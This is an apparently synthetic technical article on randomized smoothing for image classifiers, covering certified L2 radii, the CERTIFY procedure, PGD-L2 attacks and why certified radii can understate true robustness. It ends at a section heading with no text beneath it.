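# Certified radii and PGD-L2 attack results for randomized smoothing classifiers

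## Smoothed classifiers, certified radii and L2 attacks

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the input by less than a known distance. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The distance increases with that answer's lead over the others. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its present form, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still start from its formula.

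Projected gradient descent, a widely used attack on neural networks, searches for a small change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. The size of any such change it finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that does so, and the certified radius is a lower bound.

### Adversarial examples and the L2 norm

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a class such as "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, cite the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign. In digital images, the change is often too faint for people to notice.

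Here, the L2 norm measures the size of a change to an image. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. This is ordinary straight-line distance in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. An attacker limited to a given L2 norm can concentrate the change in one pixel or spread it over many. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the scale with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. A perturbation of the same norm spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image changes each number by less than one brightness level.

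The perturbations within a given L2 distance of an input form a ball around it. The ball makes the attacker's power explicit and repeatable, but it is only a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A classifier's true robust radius at an input is the L2 distance to the nearest point that it labels differently. Nobody knows this radius for a large network. Exact methods exist, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could express.

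### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Smoothing gets round the difficulty by changing the classifier whose radius one has to find. Call the ordinary network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns whichever class f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of the image receives independent noise drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The designer picks σ, the noise level, once and uses it for all inputs. The noise is far larger than the perturbations at issue. At σ = 0.25 on a 224 by 224 colour image, its L2 norm is typically about 97, while the certified radii are below 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random perturbation as drowning out the small adversarial one.

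Now suppose that, at an input x, the base classifier returns its most frequent class with probability pA under noise, and the runner-up with probability pB. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z standard deviations. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share to a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09, and the value grows slowly but without limit as the share approaches 1. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of about 0.27. The proof works by finding the worst base classifier consistent with pA and pB, and is relevant to how much the formula leaves out.

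The theorem holds whatever kind of function f is, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the property that lets smoothing apply to any classifier without modification. But if f gives scattered answers under noise, pA is low and the radius is tiny or does not exist. An ordinary network tends to fail this way because it saw no noisy images in training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier is trained only on clean data.

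The usual remedy is to train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Cohen and colleagues varied the training noise while holding the smoothing noise fixed. Any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. A newer remedy puts a denoiser in front of a classifier, so that f cleans the noisy image before labeling it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way, with diffusion models (image generators that remove noise step by step) as the denoisers.

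### PREDICT and CERTIFY

No one can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so no one can evaluate g exactly either. Cohen and colleagues therefore give two sampling procedures, each with a failure probability α that the user sets. Here, a vote is the base classifier's answer on one noisy copy.

PREDICT estimates only the label. It feeds n noisy copies of the input to f, counts the votes, and uses a two-sided binomial test to check whether the two leading classes could be equally likely. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains. At α = 0.001, with 100 votes all going to two classes, it needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to return an answer. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. PREDICT is also fairly fast. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds on 2019 hardware, and PREDICT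 abstained on 12% of inputs. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000.

CERTIFY returns a label together with a radius, and needs many more votes:

1. Draw a small number n₀ of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and take the most common class as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw a large number n of fresh copies (100,000 in the original experiments) and count the votes for that one class.
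3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius; if not, abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh draw because the class that won the first count probably did so partly by luck, and reusing the same votes would bias the estimate upward. For step 3, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard result for yes-or-no counts. It is the value of pA at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. The true pA lies below the bound in at most a fraction α of runs.

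CERTIFY makes no separate estimate of the runner-up. It assumes the worst, that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival, and sets pB = 1 − pA. Since the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equals −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA),

with the lower bound standing in for pA. In the example above, with pA = 0.8 and pB really 0.1, this shortcut would cut the radius from 0.27 to 0.21. Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes which miss the top class mostly do go to one rival, so in practice the loss is usually small.

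### A worked certificate

If the base classifier casts 99,000 of 100,000 votes for one class on an input, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's probability is about 0.98899. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 2.290, and multiplying by 0.25 gives a certified radius of about 0.57. No perturbation with an L2 norm below this radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Such perturbations include changing a single pixel value by 145 levels, or a hundred pixel values by 14 levels each. Because the noise is sampled, the guarantee has a failure probability of at most one in a thousand.

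Sampling reduces the radius only slightly here. If pA were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58. A count of 990 votes out of 1,000 gives the same observed share, but the lower bound on pA is about 0.976, so the radius is 0.49.

The number of votes also limits the radius CERTIFY can report. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25 the maximum radius is therefore 0.95, even for a classifier that returns the same class for every input. The only practical way to certify much larger radii is to raise σ, but more noise makes images harder to classify. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that Cohen and colleagues' 2019 models classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Their base classifier was a 110-layer residual network.

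| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from the ceiling, so they don't show whether the models were fragile at those distances. Computing each certificate on one graphics card of the time took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

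### Where the certificate came from

Researchers had averaged predictions over noisy inputs as a defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, using differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. A differentially private computation adds enough randomness that changing one record barely shifts the distribution of its outputs. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the average score of the leading class exceeds that of every other class by a wide enough factor, no small perturbation can change which class leads. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on a network the size of Google's Inception, trained on ImageNet; earlier certified defences depended on the internal details of small networks.

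The privacy argument is valid but certifies a much smaller radius than necessary. For the votes in the worked example, the PixelDP bound, as restated by Cohen and colleagues, gives a radius of about 0.14 instead of 0.57. Li, Chen, Wang and Carin improved the bound later in 2018 by using an information-theoretic measure of the difference between distributions. Cohen and colleagues then derived the formula above, which gives moderately larger radii again, and proved that no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. They also replaced the name PixelDP with randomized smoothing, since their proof no longer involved privacy.

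### Attacking an ordinary network with PGD

An attack on a plain network, without added noise, starts from an input x with a known correct label y. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attack instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state this as the problem of finding, among all perturbations δ in an allowed set, the one that maximises the loss at x + δ. For an L2 attack, the allowed set is the ball ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

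Projected gradient descent, or PGD, attacks that problem in small steps. (The name is a slight misnomer, since the attack climbs the loss.) It begins at δ = 0 or at a random point in the ball, and at each step does three things. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It rescales the gradient to length 1 and moves a distance η along it. If the move has left the ball, it pulls δ straight back towards the centre until its norm is r again. In symbols,

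δ ← proj(δ + η g/‖g‖₂), where proj(z) = r z / max(r, ‖z‖₂).

For example, if r = 0.5 and a step gives δ a norm of 0.58, the projection multiplies δ by 0.5/0.58, or about 0.86. It leaves δ unchanged if the norm is 0.4.

Rescaling the gradient to L2 length η gives the best very short step of that length, because the loss changes in proportion to how far such a step goes along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues instead limited the largest change to any single coordinate (the L∞ norm). Under that limit, the best step moves every coordinate by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Rescaling also keeps the attack moving where the raw gradient is nearly zero, as it often is when a network is very confident.

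The attacker has to choose the step size η, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and poor choices make a defence look stronger than it is. Twenty steps of length 0.1 cover a distance of at most 2.0, so an attack that starts at δ = 0 cannot reach the edge of a ball of radius 3. Restarts matter because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The peaks were far apart but had similar heights, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated, much higher peaks that no run reached. Their evidence concerns L∞ balls and ordinary or adversarially trained networks (networks whose training includes attacked images), and it does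 not automatically carry over to a classifier that averages over noise.

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it has access to the model's gradients, while a black-box attack has access only to the model's outputs. Against a smoothed classifier, even a white-box attacker has to estimate the gradient through the noise.

### Accuracy under attack, from below and from above

A certified radius applies to a single input, so models are compared by their accuracy over a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at r is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The definition requires correctness as well as a radius because a certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within that radius, and the prediction may be wrong. Empirical robust accuracy at r is the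 share of test inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack with an L2 budget of r.

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors, whereas empirical robust accuracy is a share of all inputs. If a model has a clean accuracy of 70% and an attack succeeds on 20% of the inputs the model classified correctly, the empirical robust accuracy is 56%, not 80%. Papers differ in which of the two measures they report, and some use other denominators.

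None of these is the figure one would most like to have, the true robust accuracy at r: the share of test inputs that the ideal smoothed classifier, evaluated with exact probabilities, labels correctly at every point within distance r. But two of them enclose it. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy has a proof that no perturbation smaller than r changes its correct label, so it belongs in the true figure too. Some inputs without a proof may belong there as well, since CERTIFY can fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound. Every input that an attack flips, meanwhile, has a concrete counterexample and cannot belong in the true figure, while some that survived might have fallen to a better attack. Zhao warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and

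certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Sampling makes both the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy slightly uncertain. For the lower bound, each certificate may be wrong with probability α, so published figures are strictly approximate certified accuracies. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns such a figure into a lower bound with a stated confidence. With α = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, a figure of 49% on 500 images becomes about 48%; on 10,000 images the correction is only about 0.2 percentage points. For the upper bound, a counterexample must fool the smoothed classifier g, and confirming this requires enough fresh noise samples. Changing the base classifier's prediction on a single noisy copy doesn't show that g is fooled. Making PREDICT abstain doesn't show it either, since the ideal smoothed classifier may still be correct at that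 input.

The certified-empirical gap is a model's empirical robust accuracy minus its certified accuracy at the same radius. If a model has 49% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 and 60% accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy lies between these bounds. The 11-point gap could arise because the certificate understates the radius, because the attack misses perturbations it could have found, or both. The two percentages alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

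## Why a certified radius can fall short of the true one

Part of the gap between certified and empirical robustness can come from the certificate itself, and no attack will remove that part. The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) depends on the base classifier only through pA. Very different networks can have the same pA, and the radius has to hold for the most fragile of them. Estimating pA by sampling lowers the certified radius further.

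### The worst base classifier for a given pA

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base classifier f returns A with probability pA > 1/2 when noise is added to an input x. If an attacker adds a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian centred on x + δ, and the smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A for more than half of them. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem by finding the smallest value this share can take when only pA is known about f.

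To build the worst f, one has to label as A a region that catches a fraction pA of the noise around x, while catching as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. At a point z, the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is

exp((δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

The term δᵀ(z − x) grows with the distance of z from x in the direction of δ. The ratio depends on nothing else, so it is lowest at the points furthest back, on the side of x away from the attack. The worst f therefore fills the space with A from the back until the region holds a fraction pA of the original noise. This gives a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

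f*(z) = A if δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(pA), and B otherwise.

No other region with the same pA gives A fewer votes at x + δ than the half-space does. If part of the half-space is relabeled as B, a region of equal probability beyond the boundary must be relabeled as A to keep pA the same. The density ratio is higher beyond the boundary than behind it, so the swap gives A more votes at x + δ than it takes away. This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.

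The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and the perturbation moves the centre of the noise closer to it by ‖δ‖. The share of votes for A at x + δ is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A is guaranteed more than half of the votes under a perturbation δ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.8, this radius is 0.21. A perturbation of norm 0.1 leaves A with at least 67% of the votes, and one of norm 0.21 can reduce its share to 50%.

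With more than two classes, the worst case is that the runner-up class occupies the points furthest forward along δ, so its share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). In that case, the top class and the runner-up have equal shares when ‖δ‖ equals (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is the general formula for the certified radius.

### The same radius from a limit on slope

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof. Let h be any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over the Gaussian noise added to x. Then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

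The certificate follows if h is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ(x) is pA. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, A's vote share starts at Φ⁻¹(pA) and reaches 0 when the share is one half. It can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so reaching 0 takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(pA). If a rival class rises at the full rate while A falls, the difference between them shrinks by 2/σ per unit of distance, which gives the factor σ/2 in the general formula.

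With two classes, the certified radius equals the true one only if the vote share falls as fast as the bound allows along some straight path until it reaches one half. This happens when the base classifier assigns the predicted class to a half-space. If the share falls more slowly on every path, the true radius is larger than the certified one.

### Two senses of "tight"

Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight because no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its prediction. For the same reason, pA and pB alone can't certify any larger region that contains the ball. Cohen and colleagues call the earlier bounds from differential privacy and information theory loose because they certify a smaller radius than the two probabilities allow.

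A certificate that is tight in that sense can still be loose, meaning smaller, and possibly far smaller, than the classifier's true robust radius. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish the two ideas by defining a "perfect" certificate, which uses complete knowledge of the base classifier, and measuring how far a certificate based on noise alone falls below it. A loose certificate is still sound, rounding errors aside. Finding out how loose the certificates of real networks are takes experiments, and Cohen and colleagues probed this with attacks at 1.5R and 2R.

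For a linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the true one. Suppose f splits the space with a flat boundary at distance m from x. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so most noisy copies of x stay on its side of the boundary, and the smoothed classifier makes the same predictions as f. The probability that a noisy copy stays on that side is pA = Φ(m/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA) = m. The true radius is also m, because a perturbation slightly longer than m and perpendicular to the boundary can change the prediction.

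### A second boundary on the other side

Adding one more boundary is enough to separate the two radii. Let the input be 0 on a line, and let f return the correct class when |x| ≤ a and the wrong class otherwise. The correct region is a slab with an edge on each side of the input. Under noise, pA = 2Φ(a/σ) − 1. After a shift of t, the share of correct votes is

p(t) = Φ((a − t)/σ) − Φ((−a − t)/σ),

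and the true robust radius is the t at which p(t) falls to one half.

For a = σ, pA is 0.683 and the certified radius is 0.48σ. At that distance, 63% of the smoothed classifier's votes are still correct, and the share does not fall to one half until 0.93σ. The certified radius cannot be larger because pA would also be 0.683 if there were a single boundary 0.48σ away with all of the wrong votes beyond it. In the slab, half of the wrong votes lie on each side, so moving the input to the right increases the wrong votes on the right but reduces those on the left.

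| Half-width a | pA | Certified radius | True robust radius | True ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8σ | 0.576 | 0.19σ | 0.59σ | 3.1 |
| 1.0σ | 0.683 | 0.48σ | 0.93σ | 2.0 |
| 1.5σ | 0.866 | 1.11σ | 1.50σ | 1.3 |
| 2.0σ | 0.954 | 1.69σ | 2.00σ | 1.2 |
| 3.0σ | 0.997 | 2.78σ | 3.00σ | 1.1 |

The ratio of the true radius to the certified radius is largest for inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. By symmetry, p(t) is flat at the centre of the slab, so a small movement away from the centre barely lowers it. As pA approaches one half from above, the certified radius shrinks in proportion to pA − 1/2, while the true radius shrinks only in proportion to the square root of pA − 1/2. For wide slabs, the two radii nearly agree.

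All of this holds unchanged in image space if the slab restricts one coordinate and leaves the others free.

### Curvature and the number of dimensions

An image has thousands of coordinates, and errors can surround it in far more than two directions. As an extreme case, suppose the correct region is a ball centred on the input, sized so that pA = 0.6. The certified radius is 0.25σ in any number of dimensions, but the true robust radius is about 4.5σ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and about 11.8σ in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour image.

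The difference arises because nearly all high-dimensional noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and are almost at right angles to any fixed perturbation δ. By Pythagoras, adding δ raises the squared length of a typical noise vector by only ‖δ‖². Half of the noisy copies fall outside the ball only once this increase reaches about 0.25σ²√(2d). No real class is a ball around a test image, but the example shows that the true radius can exceed the radius certified from a single probability by much more than it does for the slab.

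Ettedgui and colleagues prove a related result for noise spread uniformly over a ball instead of Gaussian noise. They put the input at the tip of a cone and compare the perfect certificate with the usual one for different cone angles. The more sharply the boundary bends at the tip, the more the usual certificate understates the share of correct votes that remains after an attack. In the limit of an infinitely thin cone and many dimensions, the usual certificate guarantees a share near 0 when the actual share is 1. The dependence on curvature also holds for Gaussian noise, as the slab and ball examples show, but this extreme case does not, because the Gaussian certified radius goes to infinity as pA goes to 1.

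They also looked for such cases in trained networks. For uniform noise, they prove that if a slightly wider noise ball gives the top class a higher probability, the usual certificate is smaller than the perfect one. They checked this condition on CIFAR-10 with three models trained on noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, widening the ball by 0.05 each time. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

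That share is only a rough guide. The test misses some loose certificates, such as that of a slab somewhat narrower than the noise ball. It can also wrongly flag a certificate as loose, because a neural network's two probabilities have to be estimated from samples, and when they are almost equal, chance alone would make the second estimate larger about half the time. The test also doesn't measure how loose a certificate is.

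### What sampling takes off the radius

The radii so far used the exact pA. With n sampled votes, the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001, this ceiling is 1.83σ for 200 votes, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for the usual 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. It rises slowly because the bell curve's tail is thin, so each further increase in the radius needs many more unanimous votes than the last.

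The failure probability α matters less. Cutting it from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers the ceiling on the certified radius for 100,000 votes from 3.81σ to 3.68σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

For the slab with a = 2σ, the true radius is 2.00σ, but the formula gives 1.69σ even with the exact pA, because it doesn't take the classifier's shape into account. Estimating pA from samples lowers the radius further. If 95,450 of 100,000 votes are correct, which is the expected number, the certified radius is 1.67σ. If 191 of 200 are correct, about the same share, it is 1.23σ. With few votes, the loss from sampling can therefore be larger than the loss from the formula.

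CERTIFY also replaces pB with 1 − pA. This matters most when the votes scatter over many classes, as they do at high noise levels. Suppose the top class gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 15%. The general formula gives a radius of 0.46σ, but CERTIFY sets pB to 0.55 and abstains.

Estimating pB separately requires a wider safety margin, because the votes determine which class counts as the runner-up. Some earlier methods split the allowed failure probability α between only two classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) gives a counterexample in which this is invalid. The safe correction divides α by the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may then fail with a probability of at most one in a million, and its safety margin grows from about 3.1 to 4.8 standard errors.

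Delattre and colleagues use the first small batch of votes to sort the classes into three to five groups, and correct for the number of groups. The top class and the runner-up each form their own group. The remaining classes share one, unless their combined votes exceed the runner-up's, in which case the method splits some of them off. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes, the full 1,000-class correction did well at large perturbations, and CERTIFY's shortcut did well at small ones. Grouping was a compromise between the two and needed no extra runs of the network. Delattre and colleagues conclude that loose confidence intervals do not fully explain the gap between certified and empirical robustness.

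### A second noise distribution

Certifying a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier requires knowing more about the base classifier than pA. A second measurement with different noise can rule out the half-space. In the slab with a = σ, halving the noise level raises the share of correct votes from 68% to 95%. The half-space that also starts at 68% would reach only 83%, so it cannot be the base classifier.

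In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the smoothing noise as it is and draw a second set of votes from another distribution, either a narrower version of the same noise or one cut off beyond a certain length. They then search for the worst base classifier that matches both vote shares. The Neyman-Pearson argument doesn't suffice for two constraints, so they solve an optimisation problem numerically for each candidate radius, rounding so that numerical error can't inflate the certified radius. The second noise is used only for certification, so the smoothed classifier's predictions and clean accuracy don't change.

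Both certificates used 100,000 votes per image, which the new method split equally between its two distributions. The smoothing noise was a generalised Gaussian, a variant of the bell curve with more of its probability near the centre. The base classifiers were trained on noisy images. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images certified at each radius, taking the best of three noise levels.

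| Dataset and certificate, by radius r | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 41.3 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, standard | 47.0 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 5.7 |

Each pair of rows uses the same model, so the differences measure the looseness that the second set of votes removed. They are at most five percentage points, but at the larger radii they are a substantial fraction of the total. The certified radius roughly doubled on one ImageNet model that was trained with ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with the generalised kind. Li and colleagues trained the models in the table on the generalised noise, which raised the certificates overall but favoured the standard certificate.

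In theory, their method can certify much more. If the base classifier makes no mistakes on a fixed fraction of the smallest noise vectors, double sampling with suitable generalised noise certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d in high dimensions, or about 7.8σ for an ImageNet image. But the proof assumes that the exact vote share under the second noise is known, and sampling error quickly cancels the growth with dimension. Double sampling certifies more for a given model, but it did not set a new record for certified accuracy. Li and colleagues report that ordinary Gaussian noise, with the best training methods and the standard certificate, did as well or slightly better.

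More measurements could in principle close the rest of the gap. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that votes under enough different noise distributions bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the perfect one, though in their proof the number of distributions grows exponentially with the dimension. Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, one additional distribution is enough if it covers exactly the region that the base classifier assigns to one class. But finding that region for a neural network is about as hard as the original problem.

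### Confidence scores in place of votes

Voting also discards information. A neural network gives each class a score between 0 and 1, but in a vote, a top score of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) instead use a smoothed classifier that averages each class's score over the noise and returns the class with the highest average.

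A certificate based only on the average score can be much smaller than the true radius. Suppose a class scores 0.55 on every noisy copy of an input. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere. No perturbation can lower the average, and the true radius is infinite. But a classifier that scores 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other can also average 0.55, and its radius is only 0.13σ. A certificate that uses only the average must hold for both classifiers, so it can't exceed 0.13σ.

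Kumar and colleagues therefore record how often the score exceeds each of a series of thresholds, and apply the half-space bound to each threshold separately. Suppose the score is 0.8 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.72. From the average alone, the certified radius is 0.58σ. With the distribution, the average after a perturbation of norm R is at least

0.4 + 0.4 Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − R/σ),

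which stays above one half up to R = 1.52σ. Counting votes on the same copies would give 0.84σ, though for a different smoothed classifier.

With sampled scores, the gain is smaller because one confidence statement must cover all thresholds at once. At 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, this leaves a margin of 0.6 percentage points on the share at each threshold, which caps the radius at about 2.5σ even if every score is 1. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Cohen and colleagues' 2019 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report significantly higher certified accuracy than the average alone gives, for instance at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25. Both certificates in that comparison are for averaged scores, so it does not measure how much the usual certificate for majority votes understates the true radius.

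### Using the smoothness of the base network

The score of a half-space classifier jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary, while a real network's scores change more gradually. If no score can change by more than L per unit of distance, the drop from 1 to 0 is spread over a distance of 1/L, and the worst case is less severe. Delattre and colleagues derive a certified radius for averaged scores from this condition. In a case they plot, with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, an average score of 0.8 would give a radius of 0.119 instead of 0.101 (with the shortcut for pB).

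The certificate needs a proven upper limit on L, and no useful one exists for ordinary networks. The standard method multiplies the limits of the separate layers. For a 110-layer residual network trained with σ = 0.25, this gives about 3 × 10¹², while a search near test images found changes of at most 25 per unit. For LiResNet, an architecture designed to keep L small, the standard method gave 6 and the search found 4.8 after training with σ = 0.5. The search climbs the gradient much as PGD does and can miss steeper places, so its results are estimates rather than upper limits.

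Delattre and colleagues then compared their radius with a PGD-L2 attack on this LiResNet, smoothed at σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10. The new certified accuracy was closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard certified accuracy was. But they used estimated values of L and call the result an approximation. They also did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, and acknowledge that their empirical robust accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The comparison therefore shows a possible cause of the gap but does not establish its size.

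This cause is also unlikely to have a large effect for other networks. The effect depends on the width of the ramp relative to the noise. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the ramp is twice as wide as the noise level, and the radius grows by 18%. For the residual network with L near 25 and σ = 0.25, the ramp is 0.04 wide, and the radius would grow by less than 1%. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the looseness for such a network must come from how its errors are arranged around the input, as in the slab and the ball.

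### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

Other recent methods are faster but give less certainty. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* starts from a smoothed ImageNet classifier that needs 2,000 runs of the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The method replaces the 1,950 certification runs with a single run and a simple rule, such as approving the prediction if the network's top score exceeds a threshold. Unlabelled images and smoothing bounds determine how strict the threshold has to be.

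CERTIFY limits the chance of a wrong certificate for each input, while the new rule limits the average rate at which it approves a prediction that a perturbation has flipped, here to 5%. The new rule does not guarantee this rate for any particular image or class, and the rate can exceed 5% for a given set of calibration images.

At a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, full sampling certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 runs per image, and the one-run rule approved 56.1% using 51. Both counts include the runs that choose the label. A second version, which uses full sampling whenever the one-run rule rejects an image, approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs. The approvals beyond what full sampling certified carry only the average guarantee, so they cannot count as certified radii, and up to five percentage points of the total could on average be false.

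*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses a different method to avoid running the network on noisy images. It runs the network once on the clean image and approximates the inner layers by a linear function around that point. It uses this to approximate the distribution of class scores under noise. It then draws votes from that distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network, and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound on pA from them. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and higher certified accuracy than ordinary sampling without training on noisy images.

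The confidence bound accounts for sampling error when drawing from the approximate distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. The paper gives a theoretical argument that the certificates are valid, but the linear approximation assumes small noise, and smoothing noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical norm of about 14 even on a small CIFAR-10 image.

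The higher certified accuracy is a reason for caution. The largest radius that can be certified from pA alone is σΦ⁻¹(pA), and 100,000 real votes estimate pA almost exactly. If the fast method gives the same network a clearly larger radius at the same σ, either its estimate of pA is higher than the share of real votes, or its guarantee applies to a different classifier from the one that Cohen and colleagues smooth.

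## How a PGD-L2 attack is run on a smoothed classifier

Empirical robust accuracy depends on how well the attack suits the classifier, because a correctly classified input counts as robust if the attack fails to find a perturbation that changes the prediction. Ordinary PGD doesn't suit a smoothed classifier because it needs a loss with a usable gradient, which a majority vote lacks. Even with such a loss, the attack has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of noisy copies of the input.

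### Why the vote has no usable gradient

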